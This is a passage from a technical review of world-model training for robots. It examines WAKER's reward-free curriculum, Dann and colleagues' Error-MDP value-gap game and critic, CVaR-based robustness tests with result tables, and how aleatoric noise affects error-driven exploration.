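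A larger comparison supports the general approach. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same DreamerV3 framework. Rewards based on prediction error or uncertainty did best as a group. Plain disagreement gained an average of 19.8 per cent across nine settings, compared with 18.0 and 10.7 per cent for two more elaborate ensemble methods. No reward was best everywhere. In Craftax, a game where the player must gather materials and craft tools in the right order, the best method reached only 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the game's reward. Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, did especially well there. Keller and colleagues suggest that it supplies a kind of memory that the world model lacks.

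Planning in imagination can also miss states that the model wrongly predicts are unreachable. If the model predicts that the robot can't jump a gap, no imagined rollout contains a landing on the far side. Disagreement among the networks about the jump could still lead the robot to try it, but if they all predict that it will fail, the policy has no incentive to try it.

### The value-gap game

Some errors are easy to find and hardly worth correcting. In Minecraft, Güzel and colleagues penalised the error-seeking policy for departing from a fixed, pretrained reference policy. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to thrash the camera around, turning it about twice as fast as policies under stronger penalties. The video model predicted such movement badly, so the policy scored highly, but training on the resulting data used up the model's capacity and produced visual artefacts instead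 of better dynamics.

Dann and colleagues define an error's importance by its effect on policies. Let V<sub>π</sub>(M) be the return of policy π in the real environment M, and V<sub>π</sub>(M̂) its return in the simulator M̂. They look for the simulator that solves

$$\min_{\hat{M}}\max_{\pi}\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})\right|.$$

This is a game in which one player chooses the policy with the largest gap between simulated and true return, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that gap. If the largest gap is ε, the policy with the highest simulated return has a regret of at most 2ε, by the same argument as in WAKER's bound. The theory covers one environment with one reward, so it deals with where to explore after a curriculum has chosen θ.

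Finding the worst policy directly would mean running every candidate in the real environment. Dann and colleagues replace that search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of such a problem.) It has the real environment's states, actions and dynamics, but pays the agent for the simulator's error at each step:

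$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a) = W_1\left(P(s,a), \hat{P}(s,a)\right).$$

P is the true distribution of the next state and P̂ is the simulator's. W<sub>1</sub> is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a robot's foot always lands 10 cm ahead and the simulator always predicts 11 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 cm. If the simulator always predicts 30 cm, the Wasserstein distance is 20 cm, while the total variation distance is 1 in both cases.

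Let V*(M<sub>err</sub>) be the highest return that any policy can earn in the Error-MDP. The theorem is

$$\max_\pi\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M})\right| \le \gamma L_v V^*(M_{\text{err}}),$$

where L<sub>v</sub> is the steepest rate at which a policy's simulated value can change as the state changes. As in the simulation lemma, the gap for one policy is a discounted sum of the effects of single wrong predictions. Moving the next state by a distance w changes its value by at most L<sub>v</sub>w. Adding up these changes along the policy's path gives γL<sub>v</sub> times its return in the Error-MDP, which can't exceed V*(M<sub>err</sub>).

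This version counts errors along the real path, whereas Rigter and colleagues count them along the imagined path. Both versions are valid, but they suggest different ways to train the explorer. An agent can earn the Error-MDP's rewards only by acting in the real environment, while Plan2Explore can practise in the model without taking real steps.

Dann and colleagues prove only an upper bound, although they call the theorem a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. Suppose the reward depends only on forward speed, the robot's sideways position affects nothing else, and the simulator puts the robot 10 cm too far to the left at every step. With γ = 0.99 and distances in metres, every policy earns 0.1 × 100 = 10 in the Error-MDP, yet the simulator gives every policy the right return. A policy can therefore find large errors even when the simulator gets its value right, so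 the theorem doesn't justify Dann and colleagues' claim that error-seeking is "the optimal adversarial strategy".

The bound also depends on L<sub>v</sub>, which can be enormous. For a policy that ignores the state, their formula reduces to

$$L_v = \frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_P},$$

where L<sub>r</sub> is the steepest slope of the reward and L<sub>P</sub> is the largest factor by which one simulated step can stretch the distance between two states. With γ = 0.99 and L<sub>r</sub> = 1, L<sub>v</sub> is 100 if distances never grow. It rises to 10,000 if they can grow by 1 per cent a step, and at 2 per cent the formula gives no bound at all. Two walking robots that start a millimetre apart can end up in quite different places if only one of them catches its foot. The guarantee is therefore weakest around contacts and other abrupt changes, which are also where a simulator is most likely to be wrong.

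### The critic and the coverage constant

The Error-MDP's reward contains P, which is unknown, so Dann and colleagues estimate it with a critic. This is a network D that gives each transition a score and learns to score real next states above simulated ones. It relies on a standard identity:

$$W_1(P,\hat{P}) = \max_{D}\left(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[D(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat{P}}[D(s')]\right),$$

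where the maximum is over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. During training, a penalty on the critic's gradient roughly enforces this limit. A critic needs only samples from P and P̂, though like PROWL's score it requires real outcomes. If it isn't flexible enough to tell real transitions from simulated ones, it underestimates the error.

The critic's training also only covers places where there is data. To extend the guarantee to every policy, Dann and colleagues introduce a coverage constant κ, which must satisfy

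$$d_\pi(s,a) \le \kappa\,d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

for every policy, state and action. Here d<sub>π</sub> counts the policy's discounted visits and d<sub>data</sub> is the share of the data from that state and action. With a perfect critic, the value gap is then at most γL<sub>v</sub>κ times the average Wasserstein error on the data.

At γ = 0.99, κ is at least 100, because a policy's discounted visits add up to 100 while the data shares add up to 1. If a policy spends half of its discounted time on the ledge, and one in 1,000 transitions in the data comes from there, κ is at least 50,000. If no data comes from the ledge, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void. κ is also infinite if actions are continuous and the policies of interest include every deterministic one, because data spread smoothly over the actions has zero probability of containing the exact action a policy would choose.

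A good guarantee therefore needs data from the states that misleading policies visit, and nobody knows those policies in advance. Dann and colleagues get around this by repeating four steps:

1. Draw transitions from the current sampling distribution.
2. Train the critic to tell real next states from simulated ones.
3. Train the simulator to make its predictions score higher with the critic.
4. Set the next sampling distribution in proportion to the critic's estimate of the error in each state and action.

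The final simulator is the average of the simulators from all the rounds. Dann and colleagues argue that the procedure corrects a bad critic. If the critic overestimates the error somewhere, the next round collects data there and exposes the mistake. But if the critic underestimates the error, the next round collects little data there, and the mistake can persist.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

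Dann and colleagues prove convergence for a game with the payoff

$$L(\hat{P},d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d}\left[W_1(P,\hat{P})\right] - \lambda\,\text{KL}(d \,\|\, u).$$

The simulator side chooses P̂ to minimise L, and the data side chooses the sampling distribution d to maximise it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far d departs from a fixed distribution u, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. A no-regret method is one whose average result approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. If both sides use such a method, their choices, averaged over the rounds, approach a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

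The data side's best reply to a given simulator is to sample each state and action in proportion to u × exp(W<sub>1</sub>/λ). This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature λ, the same form that WAKER-M uses to choose environments, so the theorem gives some support to that kind of rule. The four-step algorithm instead samples in direct proportion to the error, so the theorem describes a somewhat different procedure.

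The proof also requires the payoff to be convex in the simulator's predictions, which it is. But training changes a neural network's weights, and the payoff generally isn't convex in those. The data side must also be free to choose any distribution over states and actions, including ones that no policy could produce. The saddle point concerns average prediction error, which controls the value gap only through L<sub>v</sub> and κ. A separate finite-time bound for the value gap assumes that the data covers every relevant policy in every round. Sampling in proportion to error can violate that assumption, because it collects no data where the current simulator is perfect.

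Dann and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer this game to maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a simulator. Their example is a coin that comes up heads with probability 3/4 in a few rounds and 1/4 in the rest. Maximum likelihood learns the average probability, but the median, 1/4, gives the lowest average total variation error. If the 3/4 rounds become rarer at a suitable rate as the number of rounds T grows, maximum likelihood's excess error shrinks only as T<sup>−1/4</sup>, against T<sup>−1/2</sup> for a method that minimises total variation directly. But the dynamics at a given state and action don't change from round to round, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that maximum likelihood has no such disadvantage in estimating one fixed distribution. The example is most relevant when a simulator is too small to fit all the states separately, so its predictions are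 a compromise between them.

### Tests of the critic

In the first experiment, an illustrative one, an agent moves around a unit square divided by a wall with a gap a tenth of the square high. Wind in the gap pushes the agent down at half its top speed. A simulator trained on random data got the wind wrong. The critic estimated the largest errors at the wall and the gap, so the next rounds sampled heavily there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

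The second experiment uses five simulated systems with between 3 and 23 state variables. Each has sensitive regions where the dynamics change sharply, such as ground contacts, joint limits and strong drag. Dann and colleagues deliberately gave these regions too little weight in the starting data and then tested on states and actions drawn uniformly. The table shows the prediction error, averaged over five runs.

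| | Max. likelihood, all states | Critic-guided, all states | Max. likelihood, sensitive regions | Critic-guided, sensitive regions | Reduction factor, sensitive regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 |
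| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 |

The trade-off is clearest on Pendulum, where error in sensitive regions fell by more than half while average error rose by 38 per cent. Dann and colleagues interpret this as a trade of accuracy in easy regions for accuracy in critical ones. On HalfCheetah, errors in sensitive regions were almost the same as elsewhere, both before and after, so the improvement there looks general rather than targeted.

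The set-up favours the new method. The maximum-likelihood simulator trained only on the biased starting data, while the critic-guided one could collect more from the neglected regions. Any sampling rule that visited those regions might have helped, including uniform sampling or ensemble disagreement, but the experiment does not compare the critic with either. The method also had generative access, meaning it could put the system into any state, try any action and observe a sampled outcome. This is easy in a physics simulator but not with a real robot, which cannot be placed in mid-fall at a chosen speed.

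The third experiment drops that requirement and has a policy collect the data by acting. After a million real steps, Dann and colleagues trained a new policy entirely in the learned simulator and tested it in the real task. It came close to the best possible return on all four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, a pendulum and a reaching arm). A policy trained in a simulator built from an ordinary reward-seeking agent's data did badly on every task except balancing.

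This is good evidence that exploring for errors makes a simulator safer to train in. But the exploration reward was an equal mixture of the critic's score and the reward for the task used to test the final policy. Dann and colleagues include the task reward because an agent rewarded only for finding errors might explore the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen. They also describe fitting the final simulator to the collected data by maximum likelihood, so the benefit seems to come more from the choice of data than from the critic's training objective.

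A stability test on Hopper limited how much extra weight an actively chosen sample could have in training. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a limit of 3 and 0.119 with a limit of 10, where it also varied much more between runs. Maximum likelihood, which does no reweighting, had an error of 0.140, so the higher limit still helped but lost more than half of the gain. WAKER guards against a similar risk by drawing a fifth of its environments uniformly.

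### Accuracy for every task or for the known one

WAKER's objective requires accuracy throughout the dynamics, whereas the value-gap game requires it only where errors change the returns of policies under a known reward. The practical methods differ less than these objectives do. The Wasserstein error doesn't depend on reward, so the critic still counts the robot's harmless sideways displacement. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the search over policies with a critic removes the policy-aware part of the game. However, their bound then holds at once for every reward whose values change no faster than L<sub>v</sub>, an advantage they don't emphasise. Only the task reward in the exploration policy ties the data to a task. Without it, the Error-MDP is close to a reward-free method that leaves out only abrupt rewards, such as one for placing a foot on a particular pebble.

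*Sim2Act* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap between aim and method. The aim is a supply-chain simulator that is most accurate where a small error would change which action looks best. But the training objective gives more weight to large prediction errors and has no term for the ranking of actions. The method also uses a fixed dataset, so it can reweight existing data but can't collect the experience that is missing.

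Exploration guided by one task can produce a world model that works poorly for another. Sekar and colleagues let Dreamer collect data while learning to make the cheetah run forward, then used its world model for running backward and for flipping in either direction. On the new tasks, it did about as badly as a model trained on random actions, although the body and the physics were the same. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four tasks. A designer with a short list of likely tasks could compromise by collecting data with one exploration policy per task, each with an added reward for error, but every extra policy leaves fewer real steps for the others.

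## Testing whether the trained world model is robust

Choosing environments carefully and exploring them well is worthwhile only if policies trained in the finished world model do better in the real environments. Rigter and colleagues tested this for WAKER on 14 tasks of crossing rough ground or pushing blocks. WAKER's gains were large in the block-pushing tasks but smaller and less consistent in the rough-ground tasks.

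### From a frozen model to a score

The test has five steps:

1. Stop collecting data and freeze the world model.
2. Choose a task, label the stored data with its reward, and fit a reward predictor to the labels.
3. Train a policy for the task entirely in imagination.
4. Run the policy in 100 real environments drawn uniformly at random.
5. Average the results of the 10 worst runs.

That average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 0.1. "Real" here means the physics simulator that the world model imitates, since no experiment used a physical robot. Rigter and colleagues also report the average over all 100 runs, the average in out-of-distribution (OOD) environments, and the world model's worst prediction errors.

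The policy never practises in the real environments, so mistakes in the world model or the reward predictor can lower its return there. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains robot policies inside a world model that has seen no data from the target tasks, with a general vision-language model supplying the reward. These policies scored 52.3 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for policies trained on about 500 real attempts with correct rewards. On one group of tasks, less reliable rewards from the vision-language model limited the improvement. In the WAKER experiments, the reward predictor learns from the same data as the world model, so a better choice of environments could raise the score by improving either of them.

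### CVaR as a substitute for regret

WAKER's objective is low regret, but measuring regret requires knowing the best possible return in every test environment. CVaR can be computed from the policy's returns alone. It also varies less than the return of the single worst run, which may be low by chance.

However, CVaR can't distinguish a poor policy from a hard environment. In the earlier example of three terrains, a worst-case test would use only the result on the steep one and miss policy A's avoidable loss on rolling ground. WAKER is designed for minimax regret, but testing with CVaR is closer to the maximin rule.

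The problem is less serious when comparing two policies. If both do worst in the same ten environments, the best possible returns cancel out, and the difference in CVaR equals the difference in average regret there. But two policies often do worst in different environments. In the block-pushing domains, Rigter and colleagues score policies by the share of blocks that end up in the right place. As long as every arena is solvable, the best possible score is always 1, so regret is 1 minus the score. For the terrain tasks, nobody knows the best return a robot could earn on the steepest ground.

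CVaR also picks out unlucky runs. Suppose a policy is equally good in all 100 environments, but its returns vary by chance, following a bell curve with a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 50. Its ten worst runs will average about 713. Rutherford and colleagues correct for this in their tests of curricula with a known reward. They draw 10,000 levels they know are solvable, run the policy ten times on each, and select the levels where it did worst. They then run it again on those levels and report only the new results. They also compare methods level by level, which shows whether one method is better almost everywhere or only on its own worst levels.

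Other researchers used this protocol in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025), with ten training runs per method. In Minigrid, a set of grid mazes simple enough to calculate regret for, a curriculum that used the true regret did much better on the worst solvable levels than any other method.

Even with impossible levels removed, some solvable terrains allow much higher returns than others. One remedy is to train a second policy directly in the real environment and use its return as an estimate of the best possible return. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for seven learned world models on two robot-arm tasks. Policies trained in the world models improved on the policy they started from but fell short of policies trained in the original simulator. That gap is a rough estimate of regret. The world models' ranking was also similar under three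 ways of computing the reward, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Estimating regret this way for WAKER would have required training a strong policy for each task across the whole range of terrains and arenas.

### Four domains and four baselines

All four domains use camera images. Terrain Hopper puts a one-legged robot on the same kind of ground as Terrain Walker, and Car Clean Up replaces Clean Up's simple robot with a small car. The walker's tasks are walking, running, standing, flipping and walking backwards, and the hopper's are hopping, hopping backwards and standing. Clean Up and Car Clean Up each have three block-pushing tasks: moving every block to the goal of its own colour (sort), to the goal of the other colour (reverse sort), or to the blue goal (push).

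Rigter and colleagues compared WAKER with domain randomisation and three other ways of choosing environments:

- Gradual expansion draws from the full range a fifth of the time and otherwise repeats environments it has already visited, in their usual proportions.
- The hardest-environment oracle always uses the single most complex environment, which is either the highest, most closely spaced bumps or the largest arena with two blocks of each colour.
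- The reweighting oracle draws 80 per cent of its episodes from a hand-picked set of complex environments (the steep corner of the terrain range, or the largest arena with four blocks) and the rest from the full range.

Both oracles need an expert to say which environments are complex. Every method in the table below explored with Plan2Explore, and each score is the average CVaR over five training runs with different random seeds. Block-pushing scores are shares of blocks, and terrain scores are returns.

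| | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomisation | Gradual expansion | Hardest only | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sort | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.397 | 0.426 | 0.240 | 0.482 |
| Clean Up, push | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.590 | 0.628 | 0.262 | 0.596 |
| Car Clean Up, sort | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.041 | 0.624 |
| Terrain Walker, walk | 818 | 805 | 749 | 741 | 543 | 792 |
| Terrain Walker, flip | 955 | 938 | 936 | 946 | 963 | 952 |
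| Terrain Hopper, hop | 342 | 301 | 279 | 268 | 223 | 346 |
| Terrain Hopper, stand | 640 | 699 | 662 | 625 | 507 | 657 |

WAKER-M did better than domain randomisation on 13 of the 14 tasks, all but the hopper's standing task, and WAKER-R did better on 12. To test whether these results could be due to chance, Rigter and colleagues estimated the probability that a run of one method beats a run of another, across all the tasks combined. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each version of WAKER beating domain randomisation lay entirely above one half. This measure counts narrow and large wins equally, so it shows that WAKER usually helps but not by how much.

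The size of the gain varies a lot. In Clean Up, the share of blocks sorted correctly in the worst runs rose from 40 to 71 per cent. The walker's return rose by 9 per cent for walking but by less than 1 per cent for standing, where all methods except the hardest-environment oracle scored above 920. The hopper's return rose by 23 per cent for hopping, although results varied between runs by a large fraction of that gain, and fell by 3 per cent for standing, which is well within the variation between runs. Rigter and colleagues chose WAKER's temperature using Clean Up's sorting task, so that result may slightly overstate the gain. The gains in Car Clean Up, which was not used for tuning, are still large.

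### Why block pushing benefits most

Domain randomisation is an especially weak baseline in the block-pushing domains, where about 46 per cent of its arenas are empty. A curriculum can therefore improve the data a lot just by visiting fewer empty arenas.

WAKER would do this even if its error estimates were useless. If all 35 combinations of size, blocks and colours in its table had the same score, WAKER would draw them equally often in the 80 per cent of episodes that depend on scores. Arenas with four blocks would then make up about 12 per cent of all episodes, three times their share under domain randomisation, and empty arenas would fall to about 21 per cent. Gradual expansion keeps the original proportions, so it doesn't have this effect.

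So some of WAKER's advantage may come from keeping a table of combinations rather than from selecting environments by model error. None of the baselines samples the 35 combinations with equal probability, which would have separated the two effects. The error scores did have some effect on which environments were chosen, since WAKER-M consistently favoured large arenas with many blocks. On terrain, equal scores would give roughly the same distribution as domain randomisation, so the terrain results test error-based selection more cleanly. WAKER's gains are smaller there.

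### What the oracles show

The hardest-environment oracle had the lowest CVaR of any method on 13 of the 14 tasks. It trains only on the hardest environment, so its model has to extrapolate to easier ones. In Car Clean Up it sorted only 4 per cent of the blocks correctly in its worst runs. Yet in the largest Clean Up arena with five blocks, one more than it had trained on, it sorted 44 per cent on average, compared with 29 per cent for domain randomisation. Its worst runs in the ordinary test presumably came from arenas that were easy for other methods, so the worst tenth of its runs reflects gaps in its training data rather than the difficulty of the environments.

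The reweighting oracle is much stronger, with a CVaR within 6 per cent of WAKER-M's on all eight terrain tasks. An engineer who knows that steep ground is difficult can apparently get the same benefit by writing a fixed rule, at least when there are only two terrain parameters.

But in the block-pushing domains, this oracle did clearly worse than WAKER-M, and in Car Clean Up it did worse than domain randomisation on all three tasks. Rigter and colleagues suggest that it sees too little variety because most of its episodes have four blocks. It isn't obvious in advance that favouring complex environments would work for terrain but fail for blocks, so a method that adjusts to the model's errors has an advantage even if a good fixed rule exists.

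### Random exploration and average performance

Rigter and colleagues repeated the comparison with a policy that explores at random. WAKER-M still did better than domain randomisation overall, but usually by less than with Plan2Explore. The exception was the push task in Car Clean Up, where WAKER-M's gain was larger with random exploration (0.584 against 0.373) than with Plan2Explore (0.906 against 0.796). With random exploration, the walker's CVaR for walking was 244 with WAKER-M and 224 with domain randomisation. In Clean Up, both methods sorted less than 1 per cent of the blocks in their worst runs, and the hopper learned nothing useful with any method.

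On the walker's walking task, improving the choice of actions within environments raised the score several times as much as improving the choice of environments. With domain randomisation, replacing random exploration with Plan2Explore raised the score from 224 to 749. With Plan2Explore still in place, replacing domain randomisation with WAKER-M added another 69 points.

Favouring hard environments leaves fewer episodes for ordinary ones, but it didn't reduce average performance overall. Over all 100 environments, WAKER-M's average was significantly better than domain randomisation's, and WAKER-R's was about the same. WAKER-M did better on all six block-pushing tasks but slightly worse on five of the eight terrain tasks. The largest drop was in the hopper's standing task, from 794 to 729, but WAKER-M's runs there had a standard deviation of 74.

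The block-pushing averages understate the gap between the methods, because an empty arena automatically counts as fully sorted. In Clean Up, WAKER-M averaged 97.3 per cent on the sorting task and domain randomisation averaged 92.9 per cent. If 46 per cent of the test arenas were empty, which is the expected share, the averages for arenas with blocks are about 95 and 87 per cent. The worst-tenth score is less affected, since a policy's ten worst runs will normally all have blocks.

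WAKER's advantage also tended to grow with the amount of data. Rigter and colleagues trained policies in saved copies of the world model from different points in training, and WAKER was usually ahead on the worst runs from fairly early on. They suggest that WAKER might be especially effective with more data, though their longest runs were only about 8 million steps.

### Environments outside the training range

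For the out-of-distribution tests, Rigter and colleagues made the terrain steeper than in training, replaced it with stairs, or added a fifth block to the largest arena. The table shows average performance across each domain's tasks, not performance on the worst tenth.

| | WAKER-M | WAKER-R | Domain randomisation | Hardest only | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, extra block | 0.530 | 0.479 | 0.329 | 0.475 | 0.515 |
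| Car Clean Up, extra block | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.676 | 0.695 |
| Terrain Walker, steep | 660 | 648 | 603 | 665 | 674 |
| Terrain Walker, stairs | 666 | 673 | 623 | 642 | 684 |
| Terrain Hopper, steep | 322 | 299 | 260 | 297 | 300 |
| Terrain Hopper, stairs | 398 | 417 | 404 | 334 | 396 |

The gains from WAKER-M vary by task, which an average across tasks hides. On steep ground, it raised the walker's return for walking from 513 to 631, or 23 per cent, but for standing only from 919 to 941. The hopper's return for hopping on steep ground rose from 94 to 137, a large relative gain, but this is still well below the 484 it averages on ordinary terrain.

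The steep terrain and the extra block both lie just beyond the complex end of the training range. Any method that collects more data near that end should do better on them, and both oracles beat domain randomisation in all four of these tests. Stairs have a shape that no method trained on, so more data from the steepest terrain is less directly useful there. From steep terrain to stairs, WAKER-M's advantage over domain randomisation fell from 10 to 7 per cent for the walker, while for the hopper it went from a 24 per cent advantage to a 1 per cent loss.

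None of these environments is far from the training data. The steep terrain has a length scale of 0.15, compared with at least 0.2 in training, so its bumps are about a third more frequent. The stairs test keeps the same robot, and the extra-block arena is one of the sizes used in training. The experiments don't change the robot's weight, the floor's friction or the lighting.

Larger changes can make a policy fail completely. TUM-AVS's *iKCE diagnostic*, a collection of trained models and recordings, includes a simulated walker trained with DreamerV3 on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1. It walks normally at that friction and collapses when the friction is reduced to 0.1. This failure shows how much harder an OOD test could be, but it is little evidence about WAKER, which could include low friction in its training range. A more demanding test of WAKER would vary friction during training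 and then evaluate the policy at values well outside the training range.

### Measuring the model's worst errors

WAKER's curriculum is supposed to improve policies by reducing the world model's errors. Better policies alone don't prove that it does, so Rigter and colleagues measured the errors directly. They ran a policy in 200 randomly chosen environments, 200 times in each, and had the world model predict each next image. They averaged the squared difference between the predicted and actual pixels over each run, then averaged the results for the worst tenth of the runs.

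Models trained with WAKER generally had lower worst-case errors than models trained with domain randomisation. The difference was large in the block-pushing domains and small on terrain, as it was for the policies' scores. This supports the explanation that WAKER improves policies by improving the model, although better reward predictors could also contribute.

Measuring errors against real outcomes is important because a fall in ensemble disagreement alone wouldn't show that the model had improved. In another of their Push-T experiments, Khan and Šiljak gave a world model sequences of actions unlike those in its training data. By the tenth step, physical error had risen to 2.6 times its normal level, but disagreement had risen to only 1.2 times its normal level. By step 50, disagreement was lower than it was for familiar actions.

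The pixel test also has weaknesses. A small block occupies few pixels, so an error in its position may count for less than a slight error in the background. The test measures error only one step ahead, but policies train on imagined 15-step rollouts, over which errors can build up.

The results also depend on which policy generates the test runs. When Rigter and colleagues used random actions instead of a trained policy, models built from randomly collected data tended to look better relative to those built with Plan2Explore. Yet policies trained in the Plan2Explore models were far better at the tasks. A model can accurately predict what happens when a robot moves at random without having learned much about the movements a task requires, such as walking.

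### One world model for two domains

The hardest test of WAKER's generality was training a single world model on both Terrain Walker and Clean Up, for 8 million steps in total. Domain randomisation sampled each domain half the time. Rigter and colleagues again used five training runs, but evaluated only some of the tasks because computing time was limited.

"Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models" reports that WAKER-M did better than domain randomisation in both the robustness and OOD tests. For the walker, the differences were small. In walking, WAKER-M had a CVaR of 539 against 499 for domain randomisation, and in running, 195 against 193. On steep ground, its walking average was 421 against 383, but on stairs the two methods were practically equal, at 417 and 413.

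Both walking scores are far below those from separate models. WAKER-M's CVaR for walking fell from 818 to 539, and its score for sorting blocks in Clean Up fell from 0.711 to 0.348. These drops could be due to fewer training steps per domain rather than interference between the domains, because the shared model had about as many steps in total as each separate model. Testing whether one model can learn both domains without scoring lower would require a comparison with the same number of steps per domain.

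### Cost, replications and later tests

Each world model took six days to train on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Rigter and colleagues report training 120 models, which took about 720 GPU-days. Their main results seem to require more than that. Nine combinations of curriculum and exploration policy, in four domains with five runs each, make 180 models, or 1,080 GPU-days. By either count, repeating all the experiments would take a lot of computation, but comparing two methods in a single domain would need only ten models and 60 GPU-days.

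Rigter and colleagues published WAKER at the ICLR conference in 2024. As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the results or published a direct comparison between WAKER and a later curriculum. The results therefore come only from one group's experiments in four related simulated domains, all with the same world model design.

The closest later evidence comes from MIST-WM, a system by Feng and colleagues that uses a similar rule for choosing environments. They compared it with several other world models and exploration methods, including DreamerV3 and Plan2Explore, but not with WAKER. Their single-task tests didn't use the curriculum. The evidence for the curriculum itself is that it beat a random order, which supports the general idea on a newer world model. But MIST-WM also changes how the agent explores and which parts of the latent state its policy uses.

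Other recent tests of robustness address different problems. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses a world model's surprise at an observation to reject input from faulty sensors. The paper studied DreamerV3 and Cosmos, a world model with a very different design, in simulated driving, and the method preserved performance under several kinds of noise. This kind of robustness is no substitute for WAKER's, because a robot with perfect sensors can still fail on a slope that its world model has never learned to predict.

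PROWL and ConfAL-WM are the closest work on large video world models, but neither tests a curriculum over a family of environments. A direct test of WAKER's claim would have to train two video models on the same amount of data from a varied family of environments, one with error-based selection and one without, and then compare the worst results of policies trained in each model.

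## When high error does not fall: noise and hidden parameters

WAKER-M sends the robot wherever the estimated error is highest, on the assumption that more data will reduce the error, but sometimes it won't. On loose gravel, the same step from the same position may or may not end in a slip, and a model can't predict which, however much walking data it has. A curriculum that counts this unpredictability as error could keep the robot on gravel for most of its training and teach the model very little.

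### A coin on a screen

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors and remains even with infinite data. The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stay in front of it indefinitely because it can't predict any frame. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem and usually cite *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda and colleagues, 2018).

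If the television is a single pixel that shows a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, the expected squared error can't fall below 0.25. If several models are each trained on their own n flips and predict the fraction of 1s in them, the variance among their predictions is about 0.25/n.

| Flips seen by each model | Average squared error on the next flip | Variance among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 |
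| 10,000 | 0.250025 | 0.000025 |

The squared error barely changes because nearly all of it is aleatoric. The variance among the models falls by a factor of 100 because it comes only from their limited data.

The choice between these two scores matters a great deal for a curriculum. If WAKER-M scored ten environments by squared error, and the model had learned nine equally well but the tenth contained the coin, the coin's score would be three standard deviations above the mean. Even with a fifth of episodes drawn uniformly, that environment would get 63 per cent of all episodes for the rest of training. Each of the others would get about 4 per cent, instead of the 10 per cent it would get under uniform sampling. Because WAKER-M standardises its scores, these shares would be the same even if the coin affected the image only slightly, as long as the other nine scores were equal.

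Only noise that differs between environments has this effect. A television equally visible in every environment would add the same amount to every score, and WAKER-M would remove that amount when it subtracts the mean.

Using disagreement as the score reduces the extra data that the coin receives but doesn't eliminate it. If an outcome has variance σ², ideal models disagree by σ²/n after n observations, so a curriculum that kept disagreement equal across environments would collect data in proportion to σ². It would flip a fair coin about 25 times as often as a coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time. This is a reasonable use of data under WAKER's objective, because the total variation error for a coin is the gap between the estimated and true probability of heads, and after equal numbers of flips that gap is typically five times larger for the fair coin.

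### Why real ensembles may still disagree about noise

The figure of 0.25/n assumes that each model sees the same situation n times, which rarely happens with images. A 64 by 64 screen of black and white static has 2<sup>4096</sup> possible frames, so in practice no frame repeats. Networks that receive the current frame as input first have to learn that it is useless for predicting the next one. Until then, each network will fit accidental patterns, and they may disagree about every new frame. Each pixel is also a separate coin, so there are 4,096 to learn instead of one, and even ideal models would have a total variance of about 10 after 100 frames.

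How far this applies to WAKER depends on the encoder, because the ten networks predict latent states, not pixels. An encoder that discarded the static would solve the problem. But DreamerV2 trains a decoder to reconstruct the image, which somewhat favors keeping the static.

Unfinished training has a similar effect. Neural networks learn in small steps, each moving the prediction towards the latest outcomes. If a model always moves its prediction 1 per cent of the way towards the latest flip, the prediction never settles. Among models that see different sequences of flips, the variance of their predictions levels off at about 0.00126, however many flips they see. Ideal models would reach that variance after only 199 flips. Smaller steps would lower the level at which the variance settles.

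Limited capacity can also keep disagreement high. A network too small to fit every terrain will make errors on some of them, and networks with different starting weights may make different errors. The scores don't show whether the disagreement comes from limited capacity or from noise.

Shared data, by contrast, can reduce disagreement, because WAKER's networks all train on one buffer. If the first ten flips include seven heads, every network that fits them well will predict 0.7. The networks then agree, but they are all wrong by 0.2. So the coin formula describes an ideal ensemble, and a real one may disagree about noise more or less than the formula predicts.

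### What noise has cost in experiments

The available experiments put the noise in one room of a single environment and measure how the agent explores around it. They are indirect evidence about curricula, where a whole environment would be noisy.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), used Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with several rooms. Whenever the agent chose one particular action, about half of its next observation turned into random integers. They compared an agent rewarded for squared prediction error with one whose reward subtracts the noise that the model expects:

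$$r = \|s' - f(s,a)\|^2 - \lambda\,\Sigma(s,a).$$

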